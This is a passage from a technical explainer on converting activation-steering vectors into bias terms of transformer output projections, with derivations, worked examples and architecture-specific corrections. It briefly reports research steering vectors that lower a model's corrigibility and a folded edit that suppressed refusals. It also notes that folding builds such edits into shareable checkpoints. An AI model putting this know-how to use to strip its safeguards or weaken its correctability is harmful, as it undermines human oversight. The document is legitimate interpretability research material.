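# Converting steering vectors into bias terms on a transformer's output projections

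## What are steering vectors, and why store one as a bias?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. In the simplest version, an engineer adds one fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's internal state at some layer. A model steered this way may refuse more requests, write more cheerfully or flatter its users less. Adding the vector normally requires extra code at run time. But if the engineer wants to add the same vector at every token, they can often store it in the model as a bias term, a constant that a linear layer adds to its output for each token. Storing the vector this way is called folding.

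### Where a transformer layer writes

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer contains two blocks. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on every token separately. In models that normalise before each block, a layer turns the incoming stream $x_t$ of token $t$ into the outgoing stream $y_t$ in two steps:

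$$u_t = x_t + W_O\,a_t + b_O, \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Heads}\big(N_1(x_1),\dots,N_1(x_t)\big)$$

$$y_t = u_t + W_D\,m_t + b_D, \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Hidden}\big(N_2(u_t)\big)$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalisation steps. In Llama-type models they are RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and rescales each coordinate. The vector $a_t$ is the concatenated output of all attention heads, and $m_t$ holds the inner activations of the MLP. The output projections $W_O$ and $W_D$ are the last linear maps of the attention and MLP blocks, called `o_proj` and `down_proj` in Llama-type code.

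The relevant biases are the constants $b_O$ and $b_D$, which are effectively zero in bias-free architectures such as the released Llama models. A nonzero $b_O$ shifts the stream between the two blocks, so the MLP in the same layer reads the shifted version. A nonzero $b_D$ shifts the stream after the MLP, so the next layer's attention is the first block to read the change. Both shifts carry forward because later layers add to the stream rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer writes persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

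### How researchers obtain a steering vector

A single pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer in both runs and subtracted one record from the other. When they added the difference to the stream, the model completed "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." That was the most compelling of three samples, so it is mainly an illustration. Stronger evidence comes from a vector for weddings, which raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% when added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL. Turner and colleagues already likened such vectors to "virtual bias terms".

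A single pair also picks up whatever else happens to differ between the two prompts. The usual remedy is to average over many. Given a set $D^+$ of prompts that elicit a behaviour and a set $D^-$ that does not, the steering vector at a given layer is the difference of the two mean activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{p\in D^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{p\in D^-} h(p)$$

$h(p)$ is the residual stream at one chosen token of prompt $p$. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token of the user's turn and rescales the result to length one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of multiple-choice questions that are identical except for the final answer letter, and reads the stream at that letter. Because the rest of the prompt is the same, subtracting cancels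 much of what is irrelevant to the behaviour. The mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means, so the formula above also covers this case.

How well steering vectors work depends on the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector in Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility, a model's acceptance of being changed or corrected, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. For sycophancy, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector, although it should have risen, and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. The effect also depends on the vector's direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) raised the rate of one behaviour in a Llama model from 0% to 86% with a steering vector, while a random vector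 of equal length had no effect.

Steering vectors can also be trained. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer. They call these vectors layer-wise biases, although they add them to the residual stream with code.

### Adding the vector with a hook

A runtime hook is a function that the software runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its computation, and that may replace the output. For steering, the hook performs

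$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ in } S.$$

The engineer picks the strength $\alpha$ and the set of tokens $S$ to steer, and the choice of $S$ varies a good deal. Panickssery and colleagues steer all tokens after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues steer a few positions, usually at the start of the prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) steers a single position, just before the answer. A bias steers every token, always with the same $\alpha$.

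Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers on the steering vector degraded the text, and they restricted the range they used. No single strength is safe in every case, because the next block reads the stream only after normalisation. Adding a vector of length 5 changes the direction of a stream of length 10 considerably, but has little effect on a stream of length 100. Stream lengths vary with depth and between model families, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the added vector a fixed fraction of each token's own stream length, with fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A hook can do this because it can read the token's stream before adding anything, whereas a bias adds a vector of the same length to every token.

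### Prompt processing, generation and the KV cache

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill). It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding), feeding each new token back in to compute the next.

During both phases, every attention block computes a key and a value for each token. For each later token, the block compares that token's query with the keys to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, the software keeps them in a KV cache, and each decoding step runs only the newest token through the layers.

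The choice of which tokens to edit has lasting effects because of the key-value cache. If a hook adds a vector to a prompt token after layer 13, that token's keys and values change from layer 14 onward and stay in the cache for the rest of the answer. An all-position edit therefore influences an answer token both through that token's own stream and through its attention to the altered prompt. A response-only edit leaves the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged.

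Steering applied with hooks can also be lost when the inference engine recomputes its cache. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this problem with vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, which rebuilt the representations without the intervention. A bias is part of the model's ordinary computation, so a recomputed cache includes its effect.

### Why fold

The bias is the natural place to store a steering vector because it is the only part of a linear layer that adds a constant. A weight matrix multiplies its input, so its contribution changes with the input and is zero when the input is zero. Glass and colleagues embed other kinds of edit in the `o_proj` and `down_proj` matrices, such as removing a direction from the matrices' output. They point out that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of the matrices, but a bias can store the offset.

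The main attraction of folding is that the edit becomes part of the model file. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wrote a steering edit for more truthful answers into the biases of the attention output projections and published the edited Llama 2 7B as a stand-alone model. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the original steering code. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, fold in an edit that also changes the weight matrix, and they describe the result as a standard checkpoint. It needs no hooks or custom inference code, and it works with existing serving software and with quantization, the compression of weights to fewer bits. A folded bias works only if the loading software accepts a bias at that place in the architecture.

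A folded checkpoint also does not depend on a hook library, whose updates can break steering code. For example, TransformerLens, a popular research library, removed its `HookedTransformer` class in September 2026 (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, 2026), so scripts written around that class will not run on current versions.

The other reason to store a steering vector as a bias is that it requires little computation. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so a bias on one output projection requires 4,096 additions per token, whereas the attention output matrix has about 16.8 million weights. The bias takes up 8 kilobytes in 16-bit precision.

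How much time you save by folding a steering vector into a bias depends on what the bias replaces. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured the average delay between output tokens when steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Compared with vLLM without steering, the delay was 154% higher with the research library NNsight and 443% higher with TransformerLens. Very little of that increase comes from adding the vector. Serving engines record the sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single launch (*CoRun*, 2026). Research libraries run hook code on the CPU between those operations, which breaks the recording, so each operation has to be launched separately. When *OrigaMI* compiled the same steering into the graph, the delay rose by only 1.2%. Folding therefore saves a lot of time compared with a research library, but about 1% at most compared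 with a well-integrated steering system. For anyone who already runs such a system, speed is a weak reason to fold, and the main reasons are distribution and simplicity.

Other people may also fine-tune an edited checkpoint once it is shared. Glass and colleagues tested how further training affects edits to weight matrices in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the training undid only 0.4% of the edit, but the behaviour was less durable. An edit that suppressed refusals lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The supervised fine-tuning used ordinary data, roughly 0.1% of which was refusals. They did not test biases, which may respond differently, but the result is a reason to check a folded model's behaviour again after any further training.

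### What folding gives up

A hook can apply different steering to different users. Blum and colleagues' system can switch interventions on or off separately for each request in a batch. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM that lets each request override the steering vector, its strength and the layers it acts on. A folded vector applies to everyone the model serves, and turning it off means editing the loaded weights or loading another checkpoint. As a rough guide to the delay, Blum and colleagues timed a restart of vLLM at 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and about a minute for larger models such as Qwen3 32B. During a restart, the service answers no requests, and those in progress lose their caches.

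Folding also rules out any edit that depends on the text, because a bias is constant. One application in *OrigaMI* compares the stream at layer 12 with a condition vector and adds a refusal vector at later layers only if the two are similar enough. Of the ten methods that Blum and colleagues list as representative of the twenty they surveyed, seven modify activations, and three of those seven do so only when a condition holds. A constant also can't reproduce the method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which varies the steering strength from token to token to copy the effect of a written instruction more closely.

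Folding even a plain constant vector into a bias fixes its strength, which is hard to get right. Steering is "notoriously fragile" and very sensitive to strength, according to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), and using one strength for diverse inputs often gives poor results. It makes sense to search for the strength with a hook, where only one number has to change, and to fold the vector in once that number is settled. The search should steer every token, since a strength that works when only the answer is steered may be too high when the prompt is steered too.

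Whether the folded model behaves like the hooked one depends partly on whether the stored bias performs exactly the same computation as the hook. That depends on where in the layer the vector enters and whether it is constant. It also matters which tokens are steered. A hook can skip the system prompt, the user's text and the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models place before all text, but a bias reaches all of them. Steering the BOS token is risky because in many models it serves as an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its content.

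## When is adding a vector at every token exactly a bias change?

A stored bias can replace a hook if both produce the same residual stream at every token. For a dense model that normalises before each block, this takes one line of algebra. ("Dense" means that every token passes through the same MLP.) Write $x$ for the stream before a block, $z$ for the input to the block's output projection, and $W$ and $b$ for the weights and bias of that projection. The block turns the stream into $x + (Wz + b)$, and a hook then adds $v$:

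$$x + (Wz + b) + v \;=\; x + Wz + (b + v)$$

The right-hand side is what the model computes with bias $b+v$ and no hook. In a bias-free model, $b$ is zero, so the new bias is $v$. If the hook multiplies the vector by a strength $\alpha$, the new bias is $b + \alpha v$.

### From one token to a whole answer

The equation covers one token at one layer, but it implies that the hooked model and the folded model give every possible answer the same probability. When both models receive the same text, the layers below the edit are identical, so $x$ and $z$ agree at every token. By the equation, the streams still agree after the edit. The later layers have the same weights and receive the same streams, so they compute the same keys and values for the KV cache and the same probabilities for the next token. The same argument applies again after each new token is added to the text.

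Vectors added at several layers can be folded into biases one at a time, because after one is folded, the rest can still be folded in the same way. For example, Sinii and colleagues add a trained vector at the end of every layer. In a Llama model, each vector could become its own layer's `down_proj` bias without changing what the model computes.

This equivalence assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, and the two sides of the equation round in a different order. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only the even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Suppose one coordinate has $x = 256$, $Wz = 1$ and $v = 1$. The hooked model computes 256 + 1, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. The folded model computes 1 + 1 = 2, then 256 + 2 = 258. The two models should therefore agree closely but not bit for bit, and they may pick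 different tokens when two candidates are almost tied.

Training a bias should also be equivalent to training a steering vector at the same place, but Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that it is not, because the two receive different gradients. Their derivation puts a function $f$ between the bias and the stream:

$$h' = h + f(Wh + b)$$

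Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the stream $h'$, and $J_f$ the matrix of derivatives of $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the bias is $J_f^\top g$. (The published formula has an extra factor $W^\top$, which belongs in the gradient for $h$, not $b$.) The gradients for a bias and a steering vector do differ when the bias is deep inside a block, such as on the MLP's first linear layer, because $f$ then includes the activation function and the down projection. But Wu and colleagues give the biases of the two output projections as their examples, and these are added directly to the stream, so $f$ is the identity and the bias gradient is exactly $g$. The gradient for a steering vector with a fixed strength $\alpha$ is $\alpha g$, which points in the same direction for positive $\alpha$ and differs only in size, much like a change in learning rate.

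### Edits that cannot become a bias

The proof relies on four conditions:

- The vector is constant.
- The hook does nothing except add it.
- The hook adds it at every token.
- The hook adds it where the output of a linear layer enters the stream unchanged.

The first three conditions depend on the steering method, and the last depends on the architecture. Some models normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and mixture-of-experts layers combine the outputs of several down projections.

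An edit with a more complicated formula can still meet the conditions. The steering edit of Wu and colleagues has the form $h + \alpha w + c$, where $w$ is a trained vector and $c$ is a single trained number added to every coordinate. Once $\alpha$ is fixed, $\alpha w + c$ is constant, so it can be stored as the bias.

Removing a direction from the stream does not meet them. For a direction $\hat v$ of length one, the edit is

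$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

and the amount it subtracts depends on how much of $\hat v$ the stream contains. Take $\hat v = (0,1)$. A stream of (3, 2) loses (0, 2), and a stream of (3, 5) loses (0, 5). A bias of (0, −2) would be right for the first stream but would leave the second at (3, 3). Wu and colleagues suppress concepts with a variant that removes the component only when it is positive, so a stream of (3, −1) stays as it is. The same bias would push that stream to (3, −3).

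Steering every token with a fixed direction and a fixed coefficient isn't enough either, because the size of the added vector can still depend on the input. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes an edit that adds $\lambda$ times the input's own projection onto the steering vector at all token positions, which a constant bias term can't reproduce. The edit scales with the projection to reduce social bias by an amount that fits each input, since adding the same vector everywhere may correct some inputs too much and others too little. With $\lambda = -1$, the edit removes the direction.

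Other methods add a vector and then rescale the stream to its original length, so the total shift depends on the stream. With $v = (0,2)$, a stream of (2, 2) becomes (2, 4) and then, after rescaling, about (1.26, 2.53), a total shift of (−0.74, +0.53). A stream of (20, 20) ends at about (19.03, 20.93), a shift of (−0.97, +0.93). Spherical interpolation, which *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses to inject steering vectors, moves a vector along an arc towards a target direction. This shift also depends on where the vector starts, so no constant bias can replace either method.

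A bias change cannot reproduce conditional or single-position steering, because a bias of $v$ also shifts the tokens that the hook leaves unchanged. An intermediate bias such as $v/2$ is wrong for every token.

If an edit changes $h$ to $h + Ah + c$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $c$ is a fixed vector, then $c$ can go into a bias, but $Ah$ still needs code. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that Wu and colleagues compare with steering vectors, has this form. But it edits only prompt tokens, so even its $c$ can't go into a bias.

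### Which parameter stores the vector

If an edit meets the conditions, the hook's location determines which parameter to change. In the table, $E_i$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry $i$, and $\ell$ is the layer number, counted from 1.

| Where the hook adds $v$ | Parameter to change | New value | First part of the model to read the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, before layer 1 | Every row of the embedding matrix | $E_i + v$ | Attention in layer 1 |
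| Concatenated head outputs in layer $\ell$ | `o_proj` bias of layer $\ell$ | $b_O + W_O v$ | MLP in layer $\ell$ |
| Attention output in layer $\ell$, or the stream just after attention | `o_proj` bias of layer $\ell$ | $b_O + v$ | MLP in layer $\ell$ |
| Inner MLP activations in layer $\ell$ | `down_proj` bias of layer $\ell$ | $b_D + W_D v$ | Attention in layer $\ell+1$ |
| MLP output in layer $\ell$, or the stream after layer $\ell$ | `down_proj` bias of layer $\ell$ | $b_D + v$ | Attention in layer $\ell+1$ |
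| Stream before layer $\ell$, for $\ell > 1$ | `down_proj` bias of layer $\ell-1$ | $b_D + v$ | Attention in layer $\ell$ |

No attention block follows the last layer, so a shift added there goes directly to the final normalisation and then the output matrix. If the hook adds $v$ to the input of an output projection, as Inference-Time Intervention does with head outputs, the projection's weights multiply $v$, so the equivalent bias change is $W_O v$ for attention or $W_D v$ for the MLP.

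It's easy to be off by one layer. The Hugging Face `transformers` library returns a list of hidden states that starts with the embeddings, so entry 14 is the output of the fourteenth layer. That layer is `layers[13]` in the code, because layer indices start at zero. A vector meant for entry 14 therefore belongs in the `down_proj` bias of `layers[13]`.

A constant vector has the same effect whether the hook adds it to the MLP's output or to the stream after the whole layer. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recommend steering after the whole layer, but their argument concerns trained edits that depend on the activations they change. At the MLP's output, such an edit can use only what the MLP produced, which made up 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's output in their measurements on a Llama model. After the layer, the edit can also use the old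 stream, which the skip connection carries past the block. Adila and colleagues note that the two locations can be identical for an unrestricted vector, so their evidence for steering after the layer is no reason to avoid a `down_proj` bias.

#### Shifting the embeddings

There is no output projection before the first layer, so a vector added there has to go into the embedding matrix. Each token's residual stream starts as a row of that matrix, so adding $v$ to every row, including the rows for special tokens, shifts every token's stream by $v$.

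Some models multiply the embeddings by a constant $s$ before the first layer. Adding $v$ to the residual stream then requires adding $v/s$ to each embedding row $E_i$, because $s(E_i + v/s) = sE_i + v$. In Gemma models, $s$ is the square root of the residual stream's width. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, so $s = 48$.

In a model with tied embeddings, the embedding matrix $E$ also turns the final stream into logits, which the softmax converts into the next token's probabilities. Adding $v$ to every row of $E$ changes the logit of token $i$ from $E_i\cdot n$ to $E_i\cdot n + v\cdot n$, where $n$ is the final normalised stream. The extra term is the same for every token, and adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax's output, so the probabilities stay the same. This no longer works if something changes individual logits before the softmax. For example, Gemma 2 squeezes each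 logit into a fixed range, and some samplers apply a multiplicative penalty to tokens that have already appeared. Giving the output its own copy of the original matrix is safer. In a model with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, another option is to add $v$ to every row of the position table, which leaves the output matrix unchanged.

#### Why a vector cannot move between `o_proj` and `down_proj`

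The `down_proj` bias of one layer and the `o_proj` bias of the next sit only one attention block apart, but they aren't interchangeable, because that block reads only the earlier shift. With $a(x)$ for the combined output of the heads, the stream after attention is

$$x + v + W_O\,a(x+v) + b_O \quad\text{for the earlier bias}$$

$$x + v + W_O\,a(x) + b_O \quad\text{for the later one.}$$

The two differ by $W_O\,[a(x+v) - a(x)]$, which is the change in what attention writes.

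Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how much this matters in two models, using vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They trained a vector at the output of the second-to-last layer, then inserted the same vector after the attention block of the last layer. The moved vector kept more than half of its accuracy gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When they trained a new vector for the later position, it did as well as the original. Mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.8% in the Qwen model and 19.9% in the Llama model, compared with 14.3% and 11.7% without steering. The later position needs its own vector, so an engineer who folds an existing vector should keep it at the position where it was extracted or tuned.

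Moving a vector further makes the mismatch worse. Sinii and colleagues compared the shift that each token received with the average shift over all tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) was at least 0.8 one layer after the steering vector, then declined over the following layers but stayed above 0.3. A vector added equally to every token therefore shifts different tokens differently a few layers later, so a bias in a later layer can only approximate its effect.

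### Why the layers that read the stream cannot store it

The vector cannot be moved exactly into the biases of the layers that read the stream, such as the query, key and value projections of the next attention block, because the stream is normalised before it reaches them. This holds even in Qwen2.5 models, where these projections already have biases and `o_proj` and `down_proj` do not.

Take $v = (0,2)$ and an RMSNorm without a learned scale, so that it only divides the stream by its root mean square. Here is what happens to a short stream and to one ten times as long:

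| Stream | Normalised | Stream after adding $v$ | Normalised after adding $v$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (0.63, 1.26) | (−0.37, +0.26) |
| (20, 20) | (1, 1) | (20, 22) | (0.95, 1.05) | (−0.05, +0.05) |

The steering vector changes the normalised short stream far more than the normalised long one. A bias on the reading layer adds the same amount to both after normalisation, so it can't reproduce both changes. Editing the layer's weights can't reproduce them either. Without steering, both streams normalise to (1, 1), so any edit to the weights changes the layer's output by the same amount for both.

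Adila and colleagues prove a general bound for LayerNorm, which is like RMSNorm but also subtracts the mean. If two streams differ by at most $\epsilon$, their normalised versions differ by at most $\epsilon$ divided by the smaller of the two streams' standard deviations. The same proof works for RMSNorm, with the root mean square in place of the standard deviation.

The skip connection is a separate obstacle. It carries a vector added to the stream past the next block to all later ones, whereas a bias on the layers that read the stream in one block affects later blocks only through that block's output. Even without normalisation, reproducing the steering vector would require matching biases on every later layer that reads the stream, as well as a correction to the logits.

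#### When the formula $Wv + b$ is exact

A different folding formula, $\tilde b = Wv + b$, does put the vector into the layer that reads it. It follows from

$$W(n + v) + b \;=\; Wn + (Wv + b),$$

where $n$ is the direct input of the linear layer. The formula is exact in a plain feed-forward network with no normalisation or skip connections. In a transformer, it is exact when the hook adds $v$ after the normalisation step, where only the block's own reading layers receive it. The query, key and value projections then each need their own new bias. In the MLP of a Llama-type model, `gate_proj` and `up_proj` do.

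This formula can give very inaccurate results for a vector taken from the residual stream. In the example above, suppose the reading layer's weight matrix is the identity and its bias is zero. The formula turns (1, 1) into (1, 3) for both streams, whereas steering the residual stream gives (0.63, 1.26) for one and (0.95, 1.05) for the other. To use this formula, an engineer should therefore extract the steering vector, and tune its strength, at the output of the normalisation step.

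Steering after the normalisation can also work better. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that trained vectors reached only about 21% mean accuracy at layers 23 and 24 (counting from zero), compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. They then trained vectors at each step between layers 24 and 25 and found that the normalisation at the start of layer 25 caused the drop. A vector placed just after that normalisation did about as well as the one at layer 25. By the algebra above, layer 25's existing query, key and value biases can store such a vector exactly.

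One of the three biases, the key bias, is redundant in models that add position information to the embeddings. Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*, point out that a key bias adds the same number to all of a query's scores for the tokens it can attend to. This doesn't change the attention weights that the softmax computes from those scores. The key bias is not redundant in Llama or Qwen2.5, because after adding the bias, those models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so the extra term varies from token to token.

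### Storing the vector in a value bias

The value projection is a partial exception among the reading layers. Its bias can't reproduce a shift of the stream before attention, but it can act exactly like an `o_proj` bias in the same layer. Within one attention head, token $t$ gives each visible token $s$ a weight $p_{ts}$ and averages the values $V_s$ with those weights. Adding a bias $b_V$ to every value gives

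$$\sum_s p_{ts}\,(V_s + b_V) \;=\; \sum_s p_{ts}V_s + b_V\sum_s p_{ts} \;=\; \sum_s p_{ts}V_s + b_V,$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. However the head distributes its attention, its output shifts by exactly $b_V$. Joining the biases of all heads into one vector and multiplying by the output matrix gives the equivalent `o_proj` bias:

$$b_O = W_O\,b_V$$

Huang and colleagues derived this result and tested it. They fine-tuned either the value biases or the output biases of OPT-1.3B, an older open model that has both, on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Average accuracy over five runs was 93.1% with the value biases and 93.0% with the output biases.

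Folding a steering vector $v$ into the value bias requires finding a $b_V$ that $W_O$ maps to $v$. If every query head has its own value head, as in OPT, $W_O$ is usually square, and $b_V = W_O^{-1}v$ if the inverse exists. The entries of $b_V$ may be very large if part of $v$ lies along a direction in which $W_O$ produces only very small outputs.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one value head to save memory. Huang and colleagues' derivation doesn't cover this case. The heads in a group all receive the same value bias, so the equation becomes

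$$b_O = W_O\,R\,b_V,$$

where $R$ copies each value head's bias to all the query heads that share it. Every value bias still corresponds to an output bias, but most output biases no longer correspond to any value bias. In the smallest example, two query heads share one value head, each head has a single coordinate, and $W_O$ is the identity. A value bias of $c$ produces an output bias of $(c, c)$. The steering vector (0, 2) is out of reach, and the closest match is (1, 1), which shifts a coordinate that the engineer wanted to leave alone.

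Qwen2.5 7B has 28 query heads but only 4 value heads, each with 128 coordinates. Its value bias therefore has 512 adjustable numbers, while the residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, so the value bias can reach at most a 512-dimensional subspace of the possible output biases. For a vector in a random direction, the best match would capture on average a seventh of the squared length. Steering vectors are not random, so a particular one may fit much better or worse. An engineer can check by solving for $b_V$ with least squares and measuring how much of $v$ is left over. If the remainder is too large, Qwen2.5 needs a new bias on `o_proj`, as Llama does.

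## Which architectures break the conversion or change its formula?

The conversion assumes that an output projection writes directly into a single residual stream. Many recent models put another step between the projection and the stream, such as a normalisation, a fixed multiplier or a router that mixes several experts, and a few replace the single stream with several. If the extra step multiplies every token's output by the same number, the engineer can divide the vector by that number to get the bias. If it rescales each token differently, no constant bias can match a vector added to the stream.

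An ordinary bias still exactly reproduces a hook on the projection's raw output, because that hook acts before the extra step. There seems to be no published comparison of hooked and folded models for any of these architectures, so the corrections are derived from the models' formulas.

### Models that normalise a block's output

Google's Gemma models have applied RMSNorm to the input and output of every attention and MLP block since *Gemma 2* (2024). The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describe the same arrangement, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds it in GLM-4 9B. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the outputs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives its attention step as $x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x))$. OLMo 3 keeps this structure, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

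Output norms can improve a model's performance as well as its training stability. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared norm placements in models of 1.5 billion parameters. Models that normalised both the input and output of each block averaged 56.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for those that normalised only the input.

With an output norm, a bias $b$ on the projection produces the stream

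$$x + \gamma \odot \frac{Wz + b}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{RMS}(Wz + b),$$

where $\gamma$ is the norm's learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. (Gemma 2 stores this scale as its difference from 1, as the formulas in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) show.) The norm divides the bias by $\rho$, which differs from token to token. The bias also changes $\rho$, and with it the size of everything else the block writes. If $b$ is small compared with the block's own output $o = Wz$, the shift is approximately

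$$\frac{\gamma}{\rho} \odot \Big(b - \hat o\,\frac{\hat o\cdot b}{d}\Big), \qquad \hat o = o/\rho,$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream. The norm cancels the part of $b$ that points along the block's existing output and divides the rest by $\rho$.

*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (Patil, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the size of these outputs varies in OLMo 2 7B. For a 35-token text, the mean RMS of the MLP outputs ranged from 0.89 to 2.66 across the last five layers. The smallest values were 0.08 to 0.10, notably at the BOS token. By the formula above, a small bias would move such a token roughly 11 to 28 times as far as a token of average RMS.

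Once $b$ outweighs $Wz$, increasing $b$ further has almost no effect, because the normalised output has a fixed length before $\gamma$ rescales it. By then, the bias has also replaced most of what the block computed.

Leaving out the output norm can cause large errors. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention output of OLMo models into contributions from individual heads. These contributions added up to 3.05 times the correct total when the norm was left out, and 0.9999 times when it was included. In Llama 3.1, which has no output norm, they added up to 1.0008 times the correct total without any correction.

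To match a vector added to the stream, the constant has to enter after the norm:

$$x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wz) + v$$

RMSNorm has no bias that could store the steering vector $v$, because it learns only a scale, while LayerNorm learns a scale and a shift (*How Smooth Is Attention?*, 2023). In a model with RMSNorm, the engineer therefore has to change the model code to add a new parameter after the norm. If the output norm is a LayerNorm with its own bias $\beta$, changing $\beta$ to $\beta + v$ is exact. This also works in the original 2017 transformer, which normalises the sum of the stream and the block's output, $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + f(x))$, so $\beta + v$ reproduces a vector added just after the norm.

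"Post-norm" can mean either the original transformer design or an output norm like Gemma's. In the `transformers` library, `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the attention output in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but the MLP's input in Llama. Reading the layer's code is safer than relying on the name.

An engineer who can't change the code can extract and tune a new vector at the raw output of `o_proj` or `down_proj`. Using that vector as an ordinary bias then reproduces the hook exactly, including its uneven effect on different tokens.

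OLMo 2's blocks take the residual stream as input without normalising it first, which allows another approximation. Adding a bias of $Wv$ to every query, key, value, `gate_proj` and `up_proj` matrix $W$ from the hook's layer onward makes each block compute exactly what it would in the hooked model. But this requires five new biases per layer and still leaves the logits uncorrected, so adding one constant after the output norm is usually simpler.

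### Fixed multipliers

IBM's Granite models multiply each block's output by a constant before adding it to the stream. The Granite 3.1 configuration file on Hugging Face sets this `residual_multiplier` to 0.22. With a multiplier $m$, the stream becomes

$$x + m\,(Wz + b),$$

so adding $v$ to the stream requires a new bias of $b + v/m$. For Granite 3.1, which has no biases on these projections, that is about $4.55\,v$. An engineer who stores $v$ itself gets only 22% of the intended strength and may wrongly conclude that the steering vector is weak. The default multiplier in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* is 1, so the value has to come from the checkpoint's own configuration. As in Gemma, a vector folded into the embeddings needs its own correction, here $v/12$.

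Gemma 4 multiplies the whole stream instead. Its technical report explains that a scalar in each block keeps activations within the range of the 16-bit format fp16. The order of the steps is visible in Google's *Source code for maxtext.models.gemma4*: the layer adds the normalised MLP output to the stream and then multiplies the sum by a stored number $s$. Writing $u$ for the stream before the MLP, $o$ for the MLP's raw output and $c$ for a constant added after the output norm, the layer returns

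$$s\,\big(u + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(o) + c\big).$$

$c$ has to be $v/s$ to match a hook that adds $v$ after the whole layer. A hook between attention and the MLP acts before the multiplication, so a constant added after the attention norm needs no correction. The multipliers in later layers require no correction either, because they affect the hooked and folded models equally.

### Attention and MLP in parallel

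In a standard layer, the MLP reads the stream after attention has changed it. GPT-J and Cohere's Command R models run the two blocks side by side on the same input:

$$y = x + \mathrm{Attention}(N(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(N(x))$$

When a layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, neither block takes the other's output as input, so adding $v$ to either output projection's bias gives the same layer output $y$. An engineer can therefore use whichever projection already has a bias. In GPT-J, only the MLP's output projection has one. The shift then reaches both blocks of the next layer.

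### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If every expert has the same output bias $b$, the stream after the layer is

$$u + \sum_{i\in T} p_i\,(W_i m_i + b) \;=\; u + \sum_{i\in T} p_i W_i m_i + b\sum_{i\in T} p_i,$$

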